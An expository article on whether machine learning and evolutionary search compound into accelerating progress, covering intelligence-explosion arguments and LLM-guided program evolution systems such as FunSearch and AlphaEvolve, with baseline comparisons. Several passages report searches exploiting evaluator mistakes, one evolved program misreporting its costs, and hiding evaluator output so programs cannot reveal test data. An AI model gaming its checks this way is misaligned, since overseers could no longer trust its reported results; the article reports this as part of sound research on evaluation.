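# Whether improvements in machine learning and evolutionary search compound into accelerating progress

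## The question and the terms it needs

Machine learning and evolutionary search both let computers find solutions that nobody knows how to write down directly. Machine learning produces a *learned model*, a system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data or reward during training; neural networks are the usual example. *Evolutionary search* keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies and scores them, and builds the next round from the better ones. Researchers increasingly combine the two. A learned model can steer an evolutionary search towards promising candidates, and an evolutionary search can find better programs, prompts or designs for learned models. If each improvement on one side makes the next improvement on the other side easier, progress might come faster and faster. Whether it does is partly a question of measurement and partly one of mathematics, and people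 often cause confusion by using "faster" for more than one kind of growth.

### How the two methods work

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. Because the arithmetic is smooth, we can use calculus to compute the gradient, which tells us how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

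new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter *w* and the loss is (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 0 the gradient is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 0.6. The next step moves it to 1.08, and every step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. A *language model* is a learned model that predicts and writes text, including program code. It is trained by the same procedure, with billions of parameters and a loss that measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When there is no right answer to compare against, only a reward such as points in a game, reinforcement learning has the system try things and adjusts the parameters to make whatever earned reward more likely.

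An evolutionary algorithm needs much less. It needs a way to vary candidates and an *evaluator*, the automatic test that gives each candidate its score (many authors say "fitness function"). The basic version fits in five lines:

```
1  create a population of random candidates
2  score every candidate with the evaluator
3  keep the better candidates and drop the rest
4  refill the population with varied copies of the survivors
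5  go back to line 2 until the budget runs out
```

The variation in line 4 can be a random change to one survivor (mutation) or a mixture of parts from two survivors (crossover).

A toy example is a panel of 20 switches with one correct setting, and an evaluator that returns only the number of switches that are right. The panel has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings, so guessing without repeats would take about 524,000 guesses on average. An evolutionary search might instead start with four random settings that score 8, 9, 11 and 12. It drops the 8 and the 9, copies the other two, and flips one random switch in each copy. The setting that scores 12 has eight wrong switches, so its copy has an 8-in-20 chance of scoring 13. The copy of the 11 has a 9-in-20 chance of scoring 12. A bad copy uses one trial and is dropped in the next round.

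Even the simplest version of the search, which keeps a single survivor and flips one switch at a time, needs only about 59 trials on average when it starts with ten switches right. Most of those trials come near the end. An improvement takes two tries on average when ten switches are wrong but 20 when only one is, because 19 out of 20 flips then break a switch that was already right. The search also depends on partial credit. If the evaluator reported only "all correct" or "not yet", selection could not favor partly correct settings, and the search would do no better than guessing.

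### Why each might help the other

Suppose training on many panels like the switch panel had produced a model that picks a switch in the wrong position half the time, however few remain. Ten improvements would then take 20 trials instead of 59, and almost half of the saving would come from the last switch. Program code is a more realistic case. A random change to a program usually breaks it, whereas a language model trained on human code can propose an edit that runs and has some reason behind it. Evolutionary search can in turn help machine learning where gradients can't be used. Nobody can change one character of a program by a thousandth and see whether the result improves, so there is no slope to follow. The same is true of the wording of a prompt or the choice between two training methods. An evolutionary search can work on all of these, provided that somebody can score the results.

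Published work uses machine learning in evolutionary search and evolutionary search in machine learning. *Co-evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026) lists systems in which language models write, revise or combine the candidates, including AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. It also lists systems in which evolution tunes the prompts, code and configurations around a language model. A learned model can also replace the evaluator by predicting a score where the real test is expensive, although *Relation Reasoning with LLMs in Expensive Optimization* (2026) describes this use of language models as still at an early stage.

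There is some reason to expect a language model combined with evolutionary search to do better than a model working alone. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*, reviewed 152 papers, most of them from the last two years of their search period. Earlier machine-learning aids, trained on narrow families of problems, often did worse on unfamiliar ones and needed resource-intensive retraining. Language models bring broad knowledge to a new problem and can work from a description or a few examples. But when they replace the whole search, they often do worse than classical algorithms, and Zhang and colleagues list limited numerical precision and poor scaling to many variables among their weaknesses.

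### Steady doubling and acceleration

Even if both kinds of help are real, progress does not necessarily speed up. If capability starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year, its later values depend on the kind of growth.

| Kind of growth | Rule | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | Add 1 every year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Steady doubling | Double every 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
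| Accelerating | Each doubling takes a fifth less time than the last: 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on | 2 | 4 | 16 | 128 |

The accelerating row counts completed doublings only.

*Compounding* means that gains build on earlier gains, so equal percentage steps become larger absolute steps. By itself, it produces steady doubling. Money in a savings account compounds even if the interest rate never rises. *Acceleration* means that the percentage growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Only the bottom row shows acceleration. A steep curve is poor evidence of it, because the steady-doubling row gains 1 in its first year and 8 in its fourth with no change in its growth rate. The two rows would also be hard to tell apart early on with noisy measurements, since both have completed two doublings after two years.

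The doubling times in the accelerating row add up to 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so infinitely many doublings would have to fit inside five years. That is physically impossible, so some limit would break the pattern before month 60. The row is still a fair picture of what acceleration could look like for a while. Acceleration can also be gentler, with doubling times that keep shrinking but so slowly that infinitely many doublings would never fit into a finite time.

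Whether progress appears to accelerate depends on how it is measured. A quantity that doubles every year grows by larger and larger amounts, but on a logarithmic scale it rises by the same amount each year. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) concedes that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad cites a finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. A graph of transistor counts would therefore show acceleration over the same decades in which a graph of playing strength would show steady gains. A claim of acceleration means little unless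 it specifies which quantity is accelerating and why that quantity matters.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and so on, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

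Good's reasoning yields a sequence of better machines but no timetable. Chalmers distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series ends within four years. This is the accelerating row of the table with a more extreme ratio, and it holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of work.

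Chalmers calls the corresponding assumption for intelligence a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks it is plausible over a limited range but does not claim to have proved it. He also includes machine learning and artificial evolution among the methods that people could extend, because he thinks anyone who reached human-level AI by either method could soon improve the algorithm they used. But he notes that a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, might improve enormously without improving the abilities that people want for other purposes. Claims of *transfer*, in which a gain in one application produces a gain in another, therefore need separate evidence.

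The other source, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), treats biological evolution and human technology as one process that keeps speeding up because each stage uses the more capable methods of the stage before. In his account, the first steps of early life took billions of years, the major body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, after which technology replaced DNA as the faster route. The list is suggestive, but whoever makes such a list chooses the milestones, and recent ones are easier to notice. His data on computers are firmer and show acceleration in the strict sense, at least for the price of computing. Across 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century, Kurzweil found that speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and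 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

The equations in the essay are more cautious than its prose. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*:

*V* = *c*₁*W*  and  d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*,  so  d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*

Here better computers help to build better computers, as the argument requires, but the solution is an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. To match the shortening doubling times in his data, Kurzweil adds total spending on computation, *N*, which grows exponentially at its own rate. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to *N* × *V*, and the percentage growth rate of *W* becomes *c*₁*c*₂*N*, which rises with *N*. The final formula in the essay simplifies to a milder curve than the one he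 describes, but his starting equations do lead to the "double exponential" he wants, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. Even a double exponential stays finite at every date, as he says.

In Kurzweil's model, the speed-up comes from growth in spending. If spending stayed constant, the doubling times would stop shortening, however much each computer helped to design the next. He does argue in prose that cheaper computing attracts more spending, which would make spending part of the feedback loop, but in his equations spending (*N*) grows regardless of how much computers improve. *Self-sustaining acceleration*, which continues without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing hardware, is a stronger claim and requires stronger feedback than these equations contain.

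The standard doubt about all such arguments is that later improvements may be harder to find. In an illustration from Chalmers, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after, so the total increase never gets much past 21%.

Whether learned models and evolutionary search can outpace that difficulty depends on how much a model adds to a search, and whether the search adds anything that repeated sampling would not. It also depends on how much evolution improves models in return, and how strong the feedback must be, once each is improving the other, for each doubling to take less time than the last. Two further questions are whether gains in one application carry over to others, and whether the record shows acceleration or only steady improvement, in general capability scores and in customer service, driving and knowledge work.

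## How a learned model guides an evolutionary search

Random edits to a program rarely work, and the number of possible edits grows very quickly with the number of characters changed. A 100-character program has about 9,400 single-character replacements, since each character could become any of 94 others, and about 44 million two-character replacements. Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary search that evolves programs, therefore rarely edits raw text. Most systems treat the program as a tree or graph and add whole working pieces, such as an if/else block, according to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023).

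Most changes to a program do harm. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) notes that an edit as small as replacing a 2 with a 3 can completely change what a program does and make every answer wrong. Many useful changes also need several edits at once. A programmer who renames a variable has to change every line that uses it, and a program with only half of the renaming done usually crashes, so selection discards it before the remaining edits can be made.

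### Repairing several bugs at once

Lehman and colleagues tested whether a learned model could make such coordinated edits. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and introduced up to five bugs. The first four each misnamed a variable, and the fifth changed the two to a three. In each trial, a single mutation had to fix all the bugs.

The classical mutation swapped random nodes in the program's tree. The researchers compared it with a 300-million-parameter language model trained on programmers' code edits from GitHub and short descriptions of each edit. They gave the model the description "Fixed bugs". As the number of bugs rose, the success rate of classical mutation fell exponentially, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 trials. The model could repair all five in one step, and its success rate dropped only at the fifth bug,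 which was of a different kind from the others.

The chance that a random change repairs every bug falls exponentially with the number of bugs, as expected if the repairs are independent. If a change had a 1-in-20 chance of repairing each bug independently, it would repair two at once in 1 trial out of 400 and five at once in 1 out of 3.2 million. A model trained on human edits doesn't make repairs independently, because programmers who correct one misspelled name usually correct the rest.

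The comparison favored the model in some ways. A comment in the code described what the function should do, and classical mutation can't use comments. More sophisticated classical methods exist, and a full evolutionary search could often repair bugs one at a time if the evaluator gave partial credit. But the researchers also helped classical mutation by restricting it to the kind of change that the bugs required and tuning its mutation rate by hand. The test is good evidence that a model can make several related edits together, but it doesn't measure how much this speeds up a whole search.

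### Evolving robots that walk

The same paper reports a complete evolutionary search that used the model. The researchers chose Sodarace, a simulator of two-dimensional robots built from weights and oscillating springs, because the model's training data contained no examples of it. Each candidate was a Python program that described a robot, and the evaluator measured how far the robot travelled over flat ground in a fixed time. Every run started from one simple hand-written design.

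To keep the designs varied, the researchers used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid of niches and keeps only the best candidate in each. Height, width and mass were each divided into 12 ranges, and each combination of ranges was a niche, for a total of 1,728. In each step, the algorithm picked a random occupied niche, the model edited the program there, and the simulator tested the result. The new robot entered the grid if its niche was empty or it travelled further than the robot already there. Each run tested 1,024,000 edits, and most of the starting designs led to a nearly full grid.

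Lehman and colleagues then trained the model further on the edits that the search had accepted. After this training, more of the model's edits produced programs that ran, and the search found better and more varied robots. In preliminary experiments, however, further rounds of this training brought diminishing returns. They also trained language models on the evolved programs and used reinforcement learning to teach these models to design a robot for a given terrain, such as a short one for a tunnel. Some of these training runs failed, and the gain over the best of many random samples was not always large.

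### Other places for a model in the loop

A model can also perform crossover, which classically combines parts of two programs with little regard for whether they fit together. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) instead puts one to three parent programs in a prompt and has the language model write another program that follows their pattern. In tests with three model sizes on the same walking robots, including more parents in the prompt generally helped.

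A surrogate model predicts candidates' scores so that the search can run the real test only on promising ones. If the test took an hour and a prediction took a second, the search could generate 1,000 candidates and test only the 50 with the best predictions, saving about 950 hours. This helps only if the good candidates are among the 50. In an informal experiment, Lehman and colleagues trained a model on robot programs labelled with their scores. It learned to connect programs with scores for designs like those in its training data, but on an unfamiliar family of designs, its predicted ranking had a correlation of only 0.08 with the real one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Picking 50 candidates that way would be little better than picking at random. This is a serious weakness for a search meant to find unfamiliar designs, although the model was small and the researchers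 suggested that larger ones might do better.

Language models can also write the feedback that guides the next edit. A score such as 0.62 doesn't show what went wrong. In *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model diagnoses the parent program's weaknesses and describes a new strategy in words before it writes any code. The system stores these descriptions, groups similar ones and periodically lists the strategies that have stopped improving. On four computer system design tasks, these additions raised scores by an average of 20.6% over the same searches without them. That figure is for all the additions together, so it doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributes.

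### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, a *Nature* paper by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, reported the first large result from this combination. It described FunSearch, a system for problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch's results as the first discoveries made with language models on open mathematical problems.

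One of those problems is to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points in a grid with three positions in every dimension, chosen so that no three are in a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In four dimensions, the 81 points correspond to the cards of the game Set, and the largest cap set has 20 points. In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512, as Romera-Paredes (2024) reported in a conference talk.

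In FunSearch, the language model wrote only a function that assigns a priority to each point. A fixed program, written by people, then added points one at a time in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. Any function that runs therefore yields a valid selection, and its score is the number of points selected. Searching over these functions is a much smaller task than searching over all possible selections, and a short function can capture a regular pattern that would be hard to see in a list of 512 points.

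### AlphaEvolve step by step

AlphaEvolve, described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extends the method from single functions to whole files of code. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator. Special comments mark the parts of the program that AlphaEvolve should change, and everything else is meant to stay fixed. The system then repeats this loop:

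```
1  pick a parent program and a few others from the archive
2  put them in a prompt, along with their scores
3  get an edit from the language model
4  apply the edit to the parent
5  run the tests on the new program
6  store the program if it earns a place in the archive
```

The prompt contains the parent, several earlier programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add equations, advice or research papers. In some runs, a language model also writes part of the instructions, and a separate evolutionary search improves them.

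The model usually writes an edit as a passage to find in the parent and a passage to replace it with, so it can change a few lines without rewriting the file. AlphaEvolve used two models at once, the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones.

Each new program then goes through a cascade of increasingly hard tests. It moves on to the next test only if it does well enough on the earlier ones, so broken programs use little computing. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to evolve rules for what a language model should discard from its working memory. With a cascade, the study needed only about an eighth of the computing that full tests of every candidate would have taken.

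Programs that pass go into the archive. If the archive kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. To avoid this, Novikov and colleagues combine ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", separate populations that evolve side by side, but they don't give the exact rules. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for search engines, uses a similar design and describes the rules. Each island has its own grid, which sorts programs by code length and by how much they differ from other programs. New programs enter the grid by the same rule as the walking robots. From time to time, the best programs on each island migrate to neighbouring islands, and no program migrates twice.

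The choice of parents involves the same trade-off. A search that always edits its best program can get stuck when small edits stop improving it, while a search that picks parents at random makes many of its edits to weak ones. The walking-robot search picked a random niche but always used the best robot in it, which is a reasonable compromise. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the number of new candidates. It gets several programs from each request to the model, and it asks for more when an island has gone three rounds without a replacement in its grid and fewer when each of the last three rounds has brought one.

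### One cycle on packing circles

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Suppose a cycle starts with a parent program that divides the square into a six-by-six grid and puts a circle of radius 1/12 in each of 26 of the 36 cells. Its score is 26/12, or about 2.167.

The language model receives this program and its score, and proposes an edit. The new program places 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and puts the last circle, of the same radius, in a gap between four others. The radii now add up to 2.6. But the center of the gap is only 0.141 from the nearest centers, and the centers of two circles of radius 0.1 must be at least 0.2 apart for the circles not to overlap. The evaluator finds the overlap and rejects the program.

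A second edit of the same parent makes the last circle just large enough to touch its neighbours, with a radius of 0.141 − 0.1 = 0.041. This packing is valid and scores 2.541. If the new program scores higher than the one stored in its archive cell, it replaces that program and can become a parent. A later edit might replace the fixed grid with a procedure that moves and resizes all the circles together.

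AlphaEvolve often works on such procedures instead of on the final layout. For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues gave each evolved program the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs in a run were good at making large gains from a crude start, while later ones were good at making fine adjustments. On the circle problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum by about 0.07%, from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

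Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The program that found this method came from 15 successive edits to the training procedure, the starting values and the loss, whereas a single request to a model would have had to produce all of those changes at once.

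### How much a better model saves

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed one at a time, on matrix multiplication and on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One version had no evolution, so the language model received the same starting program every time. Another left the additional context out of the prompt, and another used only a small model. Each version did clearly worse than the full system, so the model, the prompt and the store of earlier programs all contribute. AlphaEvolve's results also kept improving as the researchers switched to better models.

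Their comparison with FunSearch shows how much changed between the two systems.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a larger model | None | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, feedback and background material |
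| Time for one test | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines in parallel |

AlphaEvolve needed roughly a thousandth as many samples as FunSearch. A better model probably explains part of the reduction, but AlphaEvolve also changed the prompts and the size of the edits. FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, which suggests that a stronger model helps only when the prompt contains enough information.

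Needing fewer samples doesn't always reduce the total computing required. A million programs that each take one minute to test would use about 16,700 processor-hours. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing per program, and at that rate 5,000 programs would use 500,000 hours. A better model makes it practical to search for solutions to problems with slow tests. A search that needs millions of samples can't use a test that takes 100 hours, but a company with large data centers can run such a test a few thousand times. Some of the tasks that Google gave AlphaEvolve came from Google's own computing, including the training of Gemini.

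The method also works outside Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and some of its tests used models that anyone can download.

### Agents that experiment and keep records

In AlphaEvolve, the language model proposes an edit without being able to run the program first. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, manages each island and keeps a continuous record of its work. Before it submits a program to the evaluator, the agent can write up to ten small experiments, for instance to see how the program behaves on test cases the agent has made.

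Peng and colleagues compared AgenticEvolve with an otherwise identical version that could not run experiments, and with OpenEvolve. The tasks included packing arriving items into as few bins as possible and scheduling jobs on ten machines. With all three language models they tried, AgenticEvolve had the best average results, both on the evaluator's cases, which the agents never saw, and on new ones. It matched the final quality of its rivals with far fewer official tests, but whether it cost less depended on the model and the budget. It also did better at recovering scientific equations from data.

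Peng and colleagues cite tests of how much such tools help in other systems. When researchers removed the data-analysis tool from SR-Scientist, an agent that looks for equations, the share of problems it fitted closely fell from 63.6% to 35.7% with one model, and by less with two others. In another system, which designs problem-solving rules, diagnostic tools brought solutions only one to two percentage points closer to the optimum. The benefit seems to vary a lot with the task and the model.

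*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) drops the population and keeps every program and result in a permanent log. In most evolutionary systems, a program that never becomes a parent disappears from later prompts, even if its failure was informative. LabBook's single agent can look up as many as five items in the log before writing the next program. The agent also keeps a short notebook on what it has tried, what worked and what failed, and rewrites it every round.

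On 49 open-ended programming problems, LabBook's average score exceeded that of the best of three evolutionary systems by 16.3% with one language model and by 20.9% with another. It passed the final score of AdaEvolve, one of the three, at 30.2% lower cost with the first model ($0.243 per problem instead of $0.348) and 48.8% lower with the second. On circle packing, LabBook had the best score and the lowest cost with the first model, but AdaEvolve scored higher and cost half as much with the second.

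Yuan and colleagues ran the rival systems with default settings, so tuning them might narrow the gap. LabBook also isn't strictly an evolutionary search, because it has no population and doesn't build each round from selected parents. Its results suggest that a good record of past trials can serve much of the same purpose as the population in AlphaEvolve.

The number of tested programs has also fallen, from millions for FunSearch and thousands for AlphaEvolve to 90 per run for AgenticEvolve on its two design tasks and 50 for LabBook on circle packing. These figures come from different problems, and each program from an agent can require many requests to the model and several experiments. The figures show that researchers now spend more effort on each candidate, but they can't show how fast the whole method is improving.

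### The need for a good evaluator

All of these systems need an evaluator that is automatic, fast and correct. Novikov and colleagues list the need for automatic evaluation as a limitation of AlphaEvolve, since it rules out tasks that require manual experiments. Speed matters because improvements build on one another. If a test takes a day, 15 successive edits take at least 15 days, however many candidates the system tests in parallel.

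Correctness is harder to guarantee, because a search will find any mistake in the evaluator that raises the score. If the evaluator for the circle problem did not check for overlaps, the best answer would be 26 circles of radius 0.5, all in the same place, with a score of 13. When AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply matrices, Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half numbers before checking it, so that a nearly correct method could not pass.

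A score can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. One family of walking robots travelled well on flat ground, but Lehman and colleagues found that many of its members relied on chaotic motion and were a poor starting point for other terrains, so the researchers left that family out of the later stages.

The software around the evaluator can also have gaps. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports that its version of OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers around the editable code, so an edit could change code the user meant to keep fixed. In AgenticEvolve, Peng and colleagues hid the evaluator's printed output from the agents so that a program could not use it to reveal the test data.

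People also need time to work out what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would guide it towards valid solutions. Sample counts and costs per run don't include that work.

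## Whether evolution adds anything beyond more sampling

The simplest alternative to evolutionary search is *independent sampling*, which means asking a language model for many answers, without showing it earlier ones, and keeping the best. If independent sampling does as well with the same amount of computing power, then the good results come from the model and the computing power. The population, the archive and the choice of parents would add little, so evolutionary search would contribute little to the accelerating progress that it and machine learning are supposed to produce together.

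Early evidence favored evolution. AlphaEvolve did clearly worse when its developers removed the evolutionary part. *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024), which benchmarked four evolutionary methods with nine language models, also supported evolution. Several papers from 2026 compare evolution with simpler methods more fairly, and their results make evolution look weaker.

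### Two simple baselines

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple methods against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system from Sakana AI. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones, balances building on good programs against building on less explored ones, and learns during a run which of several language models to use. Its developers reported in *ShinkaEvolve* that it set a record on the circle-packing problem with only 150 samples, and Sakana AI credits each of the three features with part of that efficiency on its *ShinkaEvolve* page. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did some of the research there, so the test did not come from a competitor.

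The two simple methods were independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The second generates 20 programs, then puts three of those that ran successfully into each prompt for the next 20, and starts over after ten rounds. It picks the three at random, so the model sees earlier work, but better programs are no more likely to be chosen. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

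| Result against ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. These are poor results for an elaborate system, but they don't show that independent sampling is as good, because it lost on the other five problems. The model seems to benefit from seeing earlier programs, even when they aren't selected by score.

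Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck could have changed several of these results. The results also depend on ShinkaEvolve's settings. Gideoni, Tang and colleagues reported in an earlier workshop paper, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of nine problems. For the later paper, the researchers tuned ShinkaEvolve because its default settings were not competitive.

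The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten difficult optimization problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential conditioned sampling beat a specialized evolutionary system called AIDE in six, but independent sampling beat it in only two.

### Help from people

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains the best known score and expert advice, such as mixing circles of different sizes and using a standard optimization routine. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached its record score in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. Three runs per prompt are too few to measure the effect precisely, but part of ShinkaEvolve's reported efficiency probably came from the advice. The same prompt made both simple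 methods slightly worse, so giving every system the same hints isn't necessarily fair.

How people set up a problem can matter even more. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. The best value before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. In that setup, the programs could build the function from only four terms. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods they ran then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new setup improved the result by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as the search had in the original setup.

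They also tried the reverse on circle packing by banning circles with a radius above 0.1. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then stopped at the same score of 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. On problems like these, the setup determines the best possible result, and any reasonable search gets close to it.

People, usually experts on the problem, choose the setup, and none of the systems in these tests could change it. The gain from 0.3521 to 0.3482 is therefore not an example of search improving itself. A language model that could find better setups on its own might be a stronger source of feedback than a better evolutionary algorithm.

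### The best of several runs

Evolutionary searches are random, but researchers often judge them on one to three runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) ran OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX 40 times each on five tasks, using GPT-5 mini and 200 iterations per run. EvoX also evolves its own rule for choosing parents.

To compare different budgets, they calculated the expected best of *k* runs. This is the highest score in a group of *k* runs, averaged over every possible group of that size from the *n* recorded runs. If the scores from lowest to highest are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, then:

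expected best of *k* = sum over *i* from *k* to *n* of *s*ᵢ × C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

The fraction is the chance that *s*ᵢ is the highest score in the group, which requires the other *k* − 1 runs to come from the *i* − 1 ranked below it.

Suppose an erratic method and a steady one have each had five runs:

| Method | Scores | Expected score of 1 run | Expected best of 2 | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
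| Erratic | 10, 12, 13, 15, 20 | 14 | 16.3 | 20 |
| Steady | 15, 15, 16, 16, 16 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 16 |

For the erratic method, 20 is the higher score in four of the ten possible pairs of runs, 15 in three, 13 in two and 12 in one, so the expected best of two is (80 + 45 + 26 + 12) / 10 = 16.3. The steady method is better for one run, and the erratic method is better for two or more.

Oved and colleagues found reversals like this in real searches. One task, their version of the Heilbronn triangle problem, was to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve was ahead with one run (0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX), but EvoX was slightly ahead with 40 (0.0352 against 0.0350). On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places cheaply, EvoX went from last with one run to first with 40. That reversal is less certain,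 because the team later found that one of EvoX's top programs for the task had misreported its costs.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

A search with a budget of 8,000 programs can go deeper, with 40 runs of 200 iterations, or wider, with 200 runs of 40. The best balance varied widely in Oved and colleagues' data. One of their tasks, PRISM, is about scheduling the servers that run language models. With a tenth of the full budget on that task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, whereas OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

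Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, studied the same choice within a single run. They fixed the number of requests to the model and divided them into rounds. In each round, the model edited the best program so far. A run with one round has no evolution, because every program comes from the same starting point. With 128 requests, the best division beat a single round by up to 0.12, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The gain varied by task and almost disappeared where scores were already near the top.

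Width matters most when the model rarely produces the right approach. If one starting attempt in 20 uses it, a single run has a 5% chance of starting with it, but 40 runs have an 87% chance that at least one does. Depth can then refine that approach. Case studies by Xing and colleagues fit this explanation but didn't test it directly.

Nobody knows the best balance for a new problem in advance, but a search can adjust it along the way. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy that starts 12 searches with various designs and keeps the best five, then two, then one. Compared with spending the same budget on five complete runs of a simple search, the policy modestly raised the average score, from 84.35% to 85.75%.

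### Counting tokens

The number of programs is also a misleading measure of how much compute each method uses. Prompts for evolution include earlier programs and grow longer during a run, while independent sampling sends the model only a description of the task. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM, 2026) therefore compares the methods by tokens, the units of text that a language model reads or writes.

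One proposal from an evolutionary system used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, and one independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000. On average, a proposal used about six times as many tokens as a sample, so a test that compares 1,000 of each gives evolution about six times the token budget.

The researchers drew 8,000 independent samples for each task and excluded programs that exploited mistakes in the evaluator. This table shows how far the three evolutionary systems were ahead of independent sampling:

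| Task | Lead with equal programs | Lead with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 31–33% | 23–28% |
| Cloudcast | 2–6% | −1 to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2–4% | 1–4% |
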